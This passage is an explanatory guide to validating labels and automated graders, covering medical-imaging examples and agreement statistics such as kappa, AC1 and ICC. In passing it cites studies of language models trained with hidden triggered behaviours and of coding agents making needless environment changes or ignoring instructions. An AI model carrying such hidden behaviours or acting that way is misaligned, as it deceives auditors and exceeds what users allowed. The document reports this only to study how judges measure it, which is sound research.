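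If the 172 cells really are invisible in the ordinary stain, they limit how well any detector that uses that stain can score. They make up 31% of the 549 antibody-assisted labels, so a detector that found all the others and made no false marks would have a recall of 69% and an F1 of 0.81.

### What the detectors could learn

Ganz and colleagues trained detectors on 84 other tissue areas that had both kinds of label, then tested them on the 20 areas from the pathologist study. The table gives *average precision*, which averages a detector's precision over the range of recall as its threshold varies. A perfect detector scores 1.

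| Detector's input | Training labels | Tested on ordinary-stain labels | Tested on antibody-assisted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stain, small network | Ordinary-stain | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Ordinary stain, small network | Antibody-assisted | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Ordinary stain, large network | Ordinary-stain | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Ordinary stain, large network | Antibody-assisted | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Both stains | Ordinary-stain | 0.66 | 0.72 |
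| Both stains | Antibody-assisted | 0.61 | 0.81 |

The detectors given only the ordinary stain gained almost nothing from the more consistent labels. The large network didn't improve, and the small one improved from 0.58 to 0.61 when the test labels were also antibody-assisted, which is little more than the variation between training runs.

The detector with both stains, which processes the two images in separate branches and then merges them, reached 0.81 on the antibody-assisted labels, so the labels were not too erratic for a network to learn. Its size doesn't explain the result, since the large network had more parameters and scored 0.60. The second image seems to give a clear advantage only where the labels depend on the antibody, because on ordinary-stain labels the detector did no better than the large network. This is strong evidence that the other detectors lacked information.

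The pathologists used the brown colour as a cue and the detector could use it too, so we would expect them to agree even about a cell that the antibody had stained by mistake. Their agreement is therefore not evidence that the labels are correct. According to the paper's methods, a single expert made the antibody-assisted training labels, while the ordinary-stain labels required two of three pathologists to agree, which could explain some of the difference between the training sets. The test labels don't have this problem, since the same 13 pathologists made both sets.

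The team then removed the 172 unrecognisable cells from the test labels, and the ordinary-stain detectors performed best on this version. This is weak evidence by itself, because removing hard cases makes most detectors look better. But the two-stain detector trained on antibody-assisted labels got worse, presumably because it kept marking the removed cells, which now counted as false positives.

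Whether antibody-assisted labels are better depends on what the count is for, even if they are closer to the biological truth. Doctors grade tumours using thresholds that come from counts in the ordinary stain. *Improving mitotic cell counting accuracy and efficiency using phosphohistone‐H3 (PHH3) antibody* (Ibrahim, Toss and colleagues, 2022) reports that applying both stains together to 97 breast cancers raised the median count from 16 to 20. Under the existing thresholds, 24 tumours moved up a grade and none moved down. Agreement between the two pathologists also improved. Those 24 tumours might have been undergraded before, or the thresholds might not suit the new method, and we can't tell which from the improved agreement.

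### Pain as the target

Doctors usually grade osteoarthritis of the knee from X-rays, on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale from 0 to 4. The grade describes damage to the joint, but patients mostly seek treatment for pain, which is only loosely related to that damage. Bedson and Croft (2008), in *The discordance between clinical and radiographic knee osteoarthritis*, reviewed population studies and found that between 15% and 81% of people with osteoarthritis on an X-ray had pain. The range is wide partly because the studies defined pain and osteoarthritis differently. *What Is the Correlation between Clinical and Radiographic Findings in Patients* found only weak correlations among people with advanced disease.

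Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than other patients whose X-rays received the same grade from a radiologist. The extra pain might come from causes outside the knee, such as stress, or from something in the knee that the grade doesn't capture. To find out which, Pierson and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to predict a patient's own pain score from an X-ray, whereas earlier models had predicted the radiologist's grade. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* uses their work as its case study.

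The data came from 4,172 people who had knee osteoarthritis or a high risk of it, and the team kept 1,295 of them for testing. Patients answered a questionnaire about pain during everyday movements, and their answers gave each knee a score from 0 to 100, with lower scores for worse pain. Black patients scored 10.6 points lower on average.

For each X-ray measure, the team fitted a regression that predicted pain from the patient's race and that measure. The coefficient on race is the gap that remains between patients with the same X-ray result. With the standard grade, the remaining gap was 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for 9% of the original gap (95% confidence interval 3% to 16%). With the network's score, it was 6.1 points, so the score accounted for 43% (33% to 56%). The score also accounted for more of the gaps in pain by income and education than the grade did.

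The network was still poor at predicting one person's pain. It explained 16% of the variation in pain scores, compared with 10% for the grade. Its scores, like the predictions of nerve fibre thickness, are more useful for comparing groups.

To check their methods, the team also trained a network of the same design to predict the radiologist's grade, and it explained 87% of the variation in grades. A developer who chose between the two models by how well each predicted its own label would easily pick the grade model. But even a model that predicted the grade perfectly would account for only 9% of the racial gap in pain, so a high test score is of little use when the label doesn't fit the purpose.

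### Could the network have learned something else?

A network can pick up a patient's weight, clinic or race from an X-ray and use it as a shortcut to predict pain. To check for this, the team added race, income and education to a regression of pain on the network's score, and the coefficient on the score fell only from 0.94 to 0.83. When they instead added the recruitment site, age, sex, body mass index, earlier injuries and other factors, it fell to 0.77. The score also predicted pain better than the grade did within each racial, income and education group. The team also trained the network on four of the five recruitment sites and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each site had been the test site. On average, the score then accounted for 31% of the racial gap in pain, and the grade for 7%.

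The score was a continuous number and the grade had only five levels, which could have given the score an unfair advantage. Reducing the score to five levels of the same sizes as the grade's barely changed its performance.

These checks show that the score isn't merely a substitute for race, but they don't establish how much of the 43% is independent of race. If the network partly detected race, its score would account for some of the racial gap in the regression even where it had detected nothing wrong with the knee.

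The team removed all Black patients from the training set and compared the result with training sets of the same size that included them. Without Black patients, the score reduced the racial gap by 2.3 times as much as the grade did. With them, the average was 4.9 times. The team ran this test for a different reason, but it is the most informative one here because a network that has seen no Black patients can hardly have learned to associate being Black with pain. The 2.3 is therefore hard to explain as a shortcut. The team concludes that a diverse training set helps, and it may well help by including types of damage that are less common in other patients. But the further improvement to 4.9 could come from better detection of damage, from recognising race, or from both. The question remains open because the team could not determine which features of the knee the network uses.

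### When a subjective report is the better reference

A scan is a better reference than the patient's opinion for whether a knee has lost cartilage. But only the patient can feel how much the knee hurts, so a radiologist's X-ray grade is an indirect measure of pain. The grading scale's developers worked decades ago with white British populations, so the grade may miss more of the causes of pain in some patients than in others.

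Objective records can be poor targets too. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* mentions a study in which an algorithm for allocating health resources could disadvantage Black patients because it used health costs as its measure. A hospital can record costs exactly, but they reflect the care people received. If one group gets less care for the same illness, a model that predicts costs will rate that group as healthier than it is.

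Two people with equally painful knees may give different pain scores, and stress or another illness can affect the answer. *Radiographic Knee Osteoarthritis and Knee Pain* deals with this by comparing two knees of the same person, one that is often painful and one that isn't, using X-ray readers who didn't know about the symptoms. The person's mood and way of answering questionnaires are the same for both knees, so they can't explain a difference between them. This design is a good test of whether joint damage is related to pain, but it can't explain why one group of people reports more pain than another, because it removes all differences between people.

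Another option is to follow patients over time. In the study by Pierson and colleagues, among people who reported the same pain at the start, those with a worse X-ray score were more likely to have severe pain at later visits. The odds were 1.5 times as high for each standard deviation in the score, a result that a bad day at the first visit wouldn't produce.

### Checking a label before relying on it

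A developer with two candidate sets of labels can train a model on each and test both models on both sets, as Ganz and colleagues did. It is safest to compare models tested on the same labels, partly because average precision tends to be higher when the test labels include more positives. If a grader does badly on a set of labels even after training on labels of the same kind, it is worth investigating whether the input may lack the information, the network may be too weak, or the training set may be too small.

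The next step is to ask experts whether they can see the labelled feature in the grader's input. They should not know the instrument's result, and some of the cases should be look-alikes. If every case were positive, the experts could guess this and become more lenient. *Mitosis Detection in the Wild* (Aubreville, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) used this approach for new images in a public competition for detectors of dividing cells. One pathologist found candidates using both stains, a second judged each candidate and look-alike from the ordinary stain alone, and a third settled disagreements. Several of the organisers had also worked on the 2024 study, so this isn't independent support for the method. The first two pathologists had a kappa of only 0.48, so the final labels still depend a good deal on judgement.

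Experts can also be wrong about what an image contains. Retinal specialists did much worse than Varadarajan's model at identifying macular swelling from photographs, so a developer who dropped every case the specialists couldn't recognise would have discarded useful labels. If a model can predict a label on new patients and the developer has ruled out shortcuts, the information is in the input, even if experts can't see it. The case for removing the 172 cells is fairly strong because both the experts and the ordinary-stain detectors struggled with them.

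Adding the suspected missing input to an experimental model tests the cause more directly. The input can be too expensive for everyday use, since the developer needs it only for the experiment. If performance jumps, as it did with the second stain, the developer can supply that input in practice, remove the cases that depend on it, or keep the labels and accept that the grader will miss some positives. Ganz and colleagues recommend removing those cases because routine grading relies on the ordinary stain and restaining every slide would cost too much.

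None of these tests shows whether the label matters to anyone, so the developer also has to compare it with an outcome such as survival. Ibrahim and colleagues replaced the ordinary count with the antibody count in a model of deaths from breast cancer. A high antibody count was associated with 5.66 times the risk of death, compared with 3.63 times for the ordinary count. But the confidence intervals overlap heavily (1.92 to 16.69 and 1.49 to 8.86), and the team had chosen the cut-off for a high antibody count using the survival of the same patients, which probably makes the antibody count look more predictive than it is.

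A label can also pass an outcome check in one group of patients and fail it in another. Two studies used detectors trained on antibody-derived labels to count dividing cells in triple-negative breast cancer, a type that doesn't respond to hormone treatment. *Deep learning and manual assessment show that the absolute mitotic count* found that the count contained no information about prognosis. *Automated mitotic spindle hotspot counts are highly associated with clinical outcomes* found a strong association with outcomes in patients with early disease who had received no chemotherapy or other systemic treatment. Treatment may explain part of the difference, since Ibrahim and colleagues found that antibody counts predicted death only in patients who hadn't had chemotherapy.

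The important outcome for the knee score is whether it leads to better treatment. The team simulated a rule that offers knee replacement to people with severe pain and severe damage on an X-ray. Replacing the standard grade with the network's score would raise the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify from 11% to 22%. The simulation can't show whether surgery would relieve those additional patients' pain, and the team had no data to test this.

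## Calculating agreement between a grader and a rater

After choosing a label, developers usually want to know how well the grader's output matches a person's ratings of the same cases. The simplest measure is the share of cases on which the two agree, but this can be high by chance. If a grader and a doctor each passed 90% of cases at random, they would agree on 82% of them. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

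### Deriving kappa

Suppose a grader and a rater each pass or fail the same 200 cases:

| | Rater passes | Rater fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grader passes** | 80 | 30 | 110 |
| **Grader fails** | 20 | 70 | 90 |
| **Total** | 100 | 100 | 200 |

They agree on 80 + 70 = 150 cases, so the observed agreement, p_o, is 0.75. The chance agreement, p_e, is how often they would agree if each kept the same pass rate but gave out passes at random. The grader passes 55% of cases and the rater 50%. Both would pass a case 0.55 × 0.50 = 27.5% of the time and both would fail it 0.45 × 0.50 = 22.5% of the time, which makes p_e 0.50. Then

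κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.50

The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 0.50 therefore means the two raters' agreement was halfway between chance and perfect. Zero means they agreed no more than expected by chance, and a negative value means they agreed less.

Kappa stays the same if we swap the grader and the rater, so we can't use it to tell which of them is more lenient. Here the grader passed ten more cases than the rater, which we can see only in the table.

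### Scores with an order

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement as equally bad, which makes little sense for scores. Suppose a rater scores 100 answers from 1 to 3, giving thirty 1s, forty 2s and thirty 3s. Two graders give each score as many times as the rater does, and each disagrees with the rater on 24 answers. Both graders have a kappa of 0.64, even if the first grader's disagreements are all by one point and the second's are all by two, confusing the best answers with the worst.

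Quadratic-weighted kappa penalises each disagreement by the square of its size:

κ_w = 1 − (average squared difference observed) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

If the scores were paired at random, 48% of pairs would differ by one point and 18% by two, so the expected squared difference is 0.48 × 1 + 0.18 × 4 = 1.20. The careful grader's average squared difference is 0.24, which gives a weighted kappa of 1 − 0.24/1.20 = 0.80. The erratic grader's average is 0.24 × 4 = 0.96, which gives 1 − 0.96/1.20 = 0.20.

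Squaring makes a two-point error four times as bad as a one-point error. Linear weights, which can be used instead, make it twice as bad, and the same two graders would then get 0.71 and 0.43. Anyone who reports a weighted kappa should therefore name the weights.

### More raters, and measurements

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among three or more raters who sort cases into unordered categories. Every case needs the same number of ratings, though different people can rate different cases. Pačes-Wiles, Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *EJAI*, used it to test a language-model judge, a language model instructed to rate another system's output. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and two people decided whether evidence supported the claims in an AI system's answers about data centres. Fleiss' kappa was 0.34 for the two people alone and 0.25 when the judge was included. A single figure for three raters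 doesn't show who disagrees with whom, so it is worth calculating agreement for each pair as well.

Krippendorff's alpha can cope with missing ratings, and it has versions for categories, ordered scores and measurements. It works with disagreement instead of agreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

For two raters with complete data, alpha is usually close to kappa. On the 200 cases above it is also 0.50.

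Dobrowolska, Hintzen and colleagues (2026) chose alpha in *Tiny Moves* because they had three raters: two biology experts and a language-model judge. The team planted errors in descriptions of biological pathways, an AI system tried to repair the descriptions, and the raters judged whether the errors were still there. On 20 repaired descriptions, alpha was at least 0.90 for every pair of raters. The team calls this a sanity check, which is about right, because an alpha of 0.90 on 20 descriptions corresponds to one disagreement, and a second would have lowered it to about 0.80.

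On a harder task, the raters judged 27 pathway steps by four criteria, and alpha between the judge and each expert ranged from 0.35 to 0.70. The team reviewed the disagreements with the experts and found that the judge was more lenient than they were about temporary complexes of molecules and stricter about families of related molecules. A coefficient can't show this pattern, and leniency and strictness need different remedies.

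For numerical scores, the usual choice is the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), the share of total variation that comes from differences between cases rather than from raters or error. It has several versions. A grader that always scores ten points too high can get a perfect result on the "consistency" version but not on the "absolute agreement" version, so absolute agreement is safer if the grader's scores will replace the rater's.

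The ICC depends heavily on how much the cases differ from one another. Suppose two devices each measure nerve fibre thickness with an independent error whose standard deviation is 5 μm. Among patients whose true thickness has a standard deviation of 15 μm, the ICC is 225 / (225 + 25) = 0.90. Among more similar patients, with a standard deviation of 5 μm, it is 25 / (25 + 25) = 0.50. The devices are equally accurate in both groups, with limits of agreement of about ±14 μm. Limits of agreement are in the units of the measurement, so a doctor can judge whether 14 μm matters. They should be reported with the ICC whenever somebody will act on individual scores.

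### How prevalence changes kappa

Kappa has a similar weakness. Take a grader with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 80%, and suppose that the rater is always right. The only thing that changes from row to row in this table is the share of cases that are positive:

| Prevalence | Raw agreement | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82.5% | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 81% |
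| 27% | 81.4% | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 61% |
| 5% | 80.3% | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 18% |
| 1% | 80.1% | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 4% |

(PABAK and AC1 are alternatives to kappa, which the next part explains.)

Raw agreement barely changes, but kappa falls from 0.65 to 0.06. At a prevalence of 5%, the rater calls 95% of cases negative and the grader calls 77% of them negative. If both made those calls at random, they would still agree on 74% of cases. Agreement can therefore exceed chance by at most 26 percentage points, and the grader's false alarms eliminate most of that margin.

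For this reason, comparing kappas from different groups of patients is risky. The macular-swelling model's kappa with the scan fell from 0.57 in Thailand to 0.38 in the United States, where swelling was much rarer. If the model's sensitivity and specificity had stayed at their Thai values, the lower prevalence alone would have reduced kappa to about 0.32. The drop in kappa is therefore not evidence that the model worked less well on the American photographs, though its lower sensitivity there may be evidence of that.

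### Different ideas of chance

Now suppose a grader and a rater look for something rare in 200 cases. Both flag the same 5 cases, and both leave the same 175 unflagged. The grader alone flags 10, and the rater alone flags another 10. They agree on 180 cases, or 90%, and each flags 15, or 7.5%.

Three coefficients use the same formula, (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), and give very different answers because they calculate p_e differently:

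| Coefficient | Chance agreement for two categories | p_e here | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | The product of the two raters' flagging rates, plus the product of their non-flagging rates | 0.861 | 0.28 |
| Prevalence-adjusted, bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) | Always one half | 0.500 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 2π(1 − π), where π is the average flagging rate | 0.139 | 0.88 |

Cohen's kappa defines chance agreement as the agreement expected if two raters ignored the cases but still flagged them at their usual rates. When both raters leave 92.5% of cases unflagged, most of their agreement could arise by chance.

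PABAK sets chance agreement, p_e, to 1/k for k categories, the agreement expected if the grader and the rater each picked categories at random with equal probability. With two categories, this is a coin flip for every case, and PABAK simplifies to 2p_o − 1, which is raw agreement on a different scale.

The statistician Kilem Gwet assumed that raters guess only when a case is hard. Nobody can observe which cases those are, so his formula, AC1, estimates their share from the balance of the labels. The estimate is high when half the labels are flags and close to zero when nearly all the labels are the same. Chance agreement under AC1 therefore shrinks towards zero as the labels become more lopsided, while under kappa it grows towards one.

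None of these describes how a real grader works. A language-model judge doesn't guess at random, and it may give the same label every time because it can't detect the problem at all. In that case, AC1 treats the repeated label as a sign that the cases were easy.

### The case against kappa and the case for it

Kappa can be close to zero even when raters agree on almost everything, as its critics have long pointed out. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 200 records of AI coding agents at work, comparing their verdicts on four kinds of misconduct with the majority vote of three people. For needless changes to the computing environment and for excessive use of computing resources, every judge had a kappa between −0.02 and 0.01. The team attributes this to the rarity of these violations, which can have that effect. If people flagged two of the 200 records and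 a judge flagged two others, they would agree on 98% of the records, but kappa would be −0.01.

But rarity doesn't explain all of their results. Two of the three judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, also had kappas of 0.08 or less for whether the agent had read the right files and whether it had followed instructions. Violations of the file-reading rule were not rare in the code-generation tasks, where every agent broke it in more than a fifth of runs. Google's Gemini-3-Flash reached a kappa of 0.85 on the same file-reading labels, so the other two judges were probably bad at judging this. Do and colleagues list the kappas without the counts behind them, which makes it hard to tell an effect of rarity from a poor judge.

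Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, avoided the problem by reporting PABAK and AC1 instead of kappa. Two people checked pairs of answers that the team had built for testing judges. On 200 pairs meant to be equivalent, the two agreed 92% of the time, with a PABAK of 0.84 and an AC1 of 0.918. They both called 183 pairs equivalent and agreed on some other label for just one pair, so kappa would be only about 0.1. Leaving out kappa was reasonable here because the team wanted to show that the pairs were equivalent, and the count of 183 shows this directly. But neither that count nor the AC1 is evidence that the two people could spot a pair that wasn't equivalent.

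Kappa can also be higher for a grader with a consistent bias, even when raw agreement is the same. Suppose the grader and rater in the 200-case example at the start still agreed on 80 passes and 70 fails, but each passed 25 of the other 50 cases and failed the 25 that the other passed. Kappa would be just under 0.50. If the grader had passed all 50 and the rater had failed them, kappa would be 0.53. Raw agreement is 75% both times, but less agreement is expected by chance when the grader and rater have different pass rates.

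The best argument for kappa is that it gives a low score to a grader that never flags anything. If such a grader replaced the one in the 5/175/10/10 example, raw agreement would rise from 90% to 92.5%, PABAK from 0.80 to 0.85, and AC1 from 0.88 to 0.92, although the new grader is useless. Of the four measures, only kappa would fall, from 0.28 to 0.

In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked language models to write code for predicting things like a child's risk of being reported again to a welfare hotline. A judge, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, decided whether each model's explanation accurately described its own code. One of the authors rated 105 of the responses from newer models, and the judge agreed with the author on 102 of them (97%). But the judge had rated every explanation accurate, so it missed all three that the author found inaccurate. Kappa was 0,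 while AC1 would have been 0.97.

When one rater uses a single label and the other uses more than one, p_e equals p_o, so kappa is 0 whether they agree on 97% of cases or 50%. On the same 105 responses, the judge and the author agreed 104 times about whether the code followed an acceptable method, and kappa was 0.95. The judge looks about equally good at both tasks by raw agreement, but not by kappa.

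Zhang and Coston openly explain the zero and say they read agreement statistics alongside the disagreements, but they still kept the judge. They count a response as misleading if it confidently claims to predict the right thing but its code or explanation falls short, so a judge that overlooks inaccurate explanations will tend to make that count too low.

Kappa can also change a lot with a single judgment when one label is rare. In this example, if the judge had caught one of the three inaccurate explanations, kappa would have been 0.49 instead of 0.

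The fall in kappa at low prevalence is also less of a defect than critics suggest, because flags become less reliable as prevalence falls. In the prevalence table, four out of five flags are false at a prevalence of 5%, and 24 out of 25 are false at 1%. Kappa falls as the share of false flags grows, but AC1 rises, which is the wrong direction for anyone who wants a grader to find rare problems.

No agreement coefficient is enough to decide which of two graders is better if one kind of error matters more than another. Pačes-Wiles and colleagues compared GPT-4o with a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6-Astra, on 185 claims that each had ratings from two people. GPT-4o agreed with 90.0% of the ratings and Astra with 85.1%, but Astra's kappa was higher (0.27 versus 0.20). According to counts reconstructed from the published totals, people called a claim unsupported in 35 of the 370 ratings. Astra flagged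 the same claim in 15 of those and GPT-4o in 6. In the other 335 ratings, where the rater accepted the claim, Astra flagged it in 35 and GPT-4o in 8. Someone who wants to catch unsupported claims would probably prefer Astra, and someone who wants few false alarms would prefer GPT-4o.

Kappa is worth reporting because it can reveal a grader whose grades don't depend on the case, but it should never be the only statistic reported. Replacing it with AC1 because the data are skewed is a bad idea if the purpose is to find the rare cases.

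### Confidence intervals

Any kappa from a sample is an estimate. A common approximation for its standard error is

SE ≈ √(p_o(1 − p_o) / n) / (1 − p_e)

For the first 200 cases this gives a standard error of 0.061, so the 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from 0.38 to 0.62. The approximation treats p_e as known, although it is estimated from the same sample. Statistical software generally uses a longer formula that accounts for the uncertainty in p_e. The difference is negligible in the first example, but in the skewed example the approximation gives an interval from −0.02 to 0.58 and the longer formula gives 0.05 to 0.51.

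Both examples have 200 cases, but the second interval is nearly twice as wide as the first. Almost all the information about whether the grader and rater recognise the same problems comes from the 25 cases that at least one of them flagged.

These formulas also assume that the cases are independent. Ten photographs of one patient, or ten claims from one document, tend to repeat the same disagreement. In the study by Pačes-Wiles and colleagues, Astra flagged 15 claims that both people had accepted, and 11 of those were the same issue repeated in different versions of an answer. Their 185 claims came from only nine groups of related questions, or about 20 claims per group. If the correlation between claims in the same group were 0.1, the 185 claims would be equivalent to about 63 independent ones under a standard correction.

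*Bootstrapping* deals with this by resampling whole people or documents. With 50 patients, a researcher would:

- draw 50 patients at random from the sample, allowing the same patient to appear more than once
- take all the cases that belong to each patient drawn, and calculate kappa
- repeat this a few thousand times, and use the range that contains the middle 95% of the results

The thickness grader study resampled people for the same reason. Zhao and colleagues resampled pairs of answers 2,000 times for their estimates of bias, because each judge had seen every pair in both orders and the two verdicts on a pair should be kept together.

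Bootstrapping is unreliable with as few groups as the nine groups of questions or the five pathways behind the 27 steps in *Tiny Moves*. It also fails completely for a judge that always gives the same label. In the 105 responses with three inaccurate explanations, kappa would be 0 in nearly every resample and undefined in the rest, so the interval would run from 0 to 0. That interval is misleadingly narrow, because the sample contains only three errors to catch. An exact 95% interval for the judge's detection rate runs from 0% to 71%.

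### Verbal labels

Many papers describe kappa values in words, using a scale from the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch (1977). Landis and Koch called values below 0 "poor", values up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". They had no data on what kappa a study needs for its conclusions to hold, and they acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary.

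The grader's label in the prevalence table falls from "substantial" to "moderate" to "fair" to "slight" with no change in its sensitivity or specificity. In the 5/175/10/10 example, agreement is "fair" by kappa, but "substantial" by PABAK and "almost perfect" by AC1 if we apply the labels to those two coefficients, which Landis and Koch never intended. The interval for kappa alone runs from "slight" to "moderate". The labels also don't account for the consequences of a mistake. A kappa of 0.70 might be fine for sorting customer feedback but dangerous for deciding who gets a biopsy.

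A better way to interpret a grader's kappa with a rater is to compare it with the kappa between human raters on the same cases, because prevalence and difficulty are then the same.

### What to report

Publishing the full table of counts is most useful, because readers can then calculate any coefficient they prefer. With more than two categories, the table has a count for every combination of grader label and rater label.

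The report should also give a rate for each kind of error. In the 5/175/10/10 example, the grader flagged 5 of the rater's 15 positives, a positive percent agreement of 33% (95% confidence interval 15% to 58%). It left 175 of the rater's 185 negatives unflagged, a negative percent agreement of 95% (90% to 97%). These rates make the kappa of 0.28 (0.05 to 0.51) easier to interpret. The grader rarely raises a false alarm but misses most of the rater's positives, though the sample is too small to estimate precisely what share it misses.

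Readers also need to know how the cases were chosen and how many separate people or documents they came from. Besides the 105 responses, Zhang and Coston tested the same judge on 45 picked for their unusual methods or difficult scoring. The judge and the author agreed on whether the explanation was accurate in 43 of these, and kappa was 0.65. The judge and its instructions hadn't changed, so the rise in kappa from 0 to 0.65 doesn't mean that the judge had improved. The reported figures imply that the rise comes from just two explanations that both the judge and the author called inaccurate. Choosing difficult cases is a sensible way to test whether a grader can detect rare errors, but the resulting kappa doesn't apply to ordinary cases, so Zhang and Coston were right to report the two samples separately.

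## Comparing the grader with an expert panel and setting a pass mark

To compare a grader's kappa with the kappa between human raters, developers need several experts to rate the same cases as the grader. They also need to decide in advance how good the result has to be.

### Designing the comparison

The cases should resemble those the grader will be used on. Kumar (2026), in *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, used language-model judges to assess situation reports, the bulletins that aid agencies issue during disasters. Agencies wrote some of the reports, and language models wrote the others from social media posts. For each report, a judge marked each of 15 kinds of information, such as casualties or funding, as present, partly present or absent.

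Without seeing the judges' verdicts, Kumar labelled 100 of these items, half from agency reports and half from machine-written ones. One judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, had a kappa of 0.762 with Kumar on the agency reports but 0.470 on the machine-written ones. Each figure is based on about 50 items, so chance could explain some of the gap. But more than two thirds of the reports in the study were machine-written, so a check on agency reports alone would have made Luna look much better than it probably was on most of the reports it judged.

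A random sample reflects the real mix of cases but often contains too few of the rare ones. If 5% of answers contain a serious error, 200 random answers will include about 10 errors. A grader that catches 8 of those 10 could have a true detection rate from 44% to 97%. If it catches 48 of 60, the range narrows to about 68% to 89%. Developers can find more errors by adding extra cases that the grader flagged or that come from settings where errors are common, as long as they also sample the unflagged cases at random and weight the results back to the original proportions.

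Raters should not see each other's ratings or the grader's. A hint can change what people believe they see, as it did for the pathologists who could see the antibody stain. If the study compares two AI systems, raters also should not know which system produced an answer.

Several experts should rate every case, or at least a large shared subset. If each expert is right on 85% of yes-or-no cases and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority of three experts will be right 94% of the time, and the majority of five 97%. Real panels gain less than this because experts often make the same mistakes, which voting can't remove. Developers should keep the individual ratings as well as the majority label, because the label doesn't show whether the vote was 3–2 or 5–0.

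### Validating the final label

When a grader works in several steps, as many do, it is better to check the label used to calculate the published result than to check each step separately. If two steps are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right in only 81% of cases.

In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) studied language models that had acquired a hidden behaviour in training, such as replying in French whenever a rare string appears in the prompt. They trained an add-on that makes such a model describe its hidden behaviour, and compared it with an older add-on. One language-model judge decided whether each description matched the true behaviour. If it didn't, a second judge identified the description's main claim and assigned it to a category. The most harmful category was "hallucinated",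 a specific claim about some other behaviour, because it could mislead a person auditing the model. The judges classed 59% of the older add-on's descriptions as hallucinated, compared with 29% of the new one's.

To check the judges, the team sampled responses separately for each combination of behaviour, method and verdict, so that rare verdicts would appear. They sampled 173 responses for the matching judge, 97 for the hallucination judge and 69 for a third judge, which decided whether a correct description was broad or merely repeated examples from the training data. The six raters were the first author, three volunteers and two language models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, though the volunteers rated only some responses. None of the raters saw the judges' verdicts or knew which method had produced a response, and the team fixed the guidelines before the rating began.

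The judges' kappas with the majority of all raters were 0.53 for matching, 0.38 for hallucination and 0.15 for broad or narrow. The sample had a larger share of rare verdicts than the full set of responses, so the kappas might differ on the full set. On matching, the first author and the two AI raters had kappas of 0.64 to 0.66 with one another, higher than any of them had with the judge. This suggests the judge had consistent faults that the raters didn't share. It was also too lenient, giving about 25% more positive verdicts in the sample than the human majority did.

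Kutsyk and Zieliński then recalculated their results from the raters' labels. The older method's hallucination rate stayed at 59%, but the new method's rose from 29% to 35%. This made the older method's rate 1.7 times the new method's, compared with 2.0 times under the judges' labels. With the volunteers' ratings alone, it was 1.3 times. The new method had the lower rate in every version, but the abstract's claim that it "roughly halves" the rate is generous.

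Scaling the judge's counts by the raters' verdicts reversed another result. For a model that had learned to bring up German nationalism, the judge counted 37 broad descriptions from the older method and 13 from the new one. The scaled counts are about 4 and 11.

The recalculated hallucination rates may miss some hallucinated descriptions because they keep the first judge's decisions about which descriptions failed to match. That judge was too generous, so it may have accepted some descriptions that the raters would have called hallucinated.

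### Fixed thresholds

The simplest pass mark is a number that the grader has to reach. Kumar's project plan, written before the labelling, required agreement of at least 0.7 on 100 items but did not name the statistic. The scoring code applied the mark to raw agreement, while some of the notes applied it to kappa. Kumar therefore reported both:

| Judge | Items with a verdict | Raw agreement | Kappa |
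|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100 | 0.790 | 0.592 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 99 | 0.828 | 0.617 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 90 | 0.856 | 0.681 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100 | 0.910 | 0.799 |

All four judges passed on raw agreement, but only Gemini passed on kappa. The pass mark for raw agreement was far too low. Kumar had labelled 72 of the 100 items "present", so a judge that always answered "present" would have passed with raw agreement of 0.72 and a kappa of 0.

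Besides naming the statistic, a plan needs to specify how to treat items on which a judge returns no usable verdict. Qwen's judge had ten of these, and Kumar left them out. If they counted as disagreements, its raw agreement would be 77%, and it would drop from second place to last. The plan also needs to specify whether the estimate itself or the lower end of its confidence interval has to reach the pass mark. By the approximate formula for kappa's standard error, the lower end for Gemini is about 0.67, so none of the four judges would pass under the stricter rule.

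Another weakness is that Kumar was the only rater and had also approved the 15 categories. Kumar acknowledges that the results may therefore overstate how well the judges would agree with independent practitioners. With only one rater, the study also has no human–human agreement to compare with the judges' kappas.

Automated essay scoring has used 0.70 as one part of a stricter set of rules. Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012) proposed them in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, written at the Educational Testing Service, the organisation known for the TOEFL English exam. Their main requirements are:

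- The quadratic-weighted kappa between machine and human scores, and the correlation between them, should each be at least 0.70.
- Machine–human agreement should be no more than 0.10 below the agreement between two human raters.
- The average machine score should be within 0.15 standard deviations of the average human score.
- Within each subgroup of test-takers, the two averages should be within 0.10 standard deviations.

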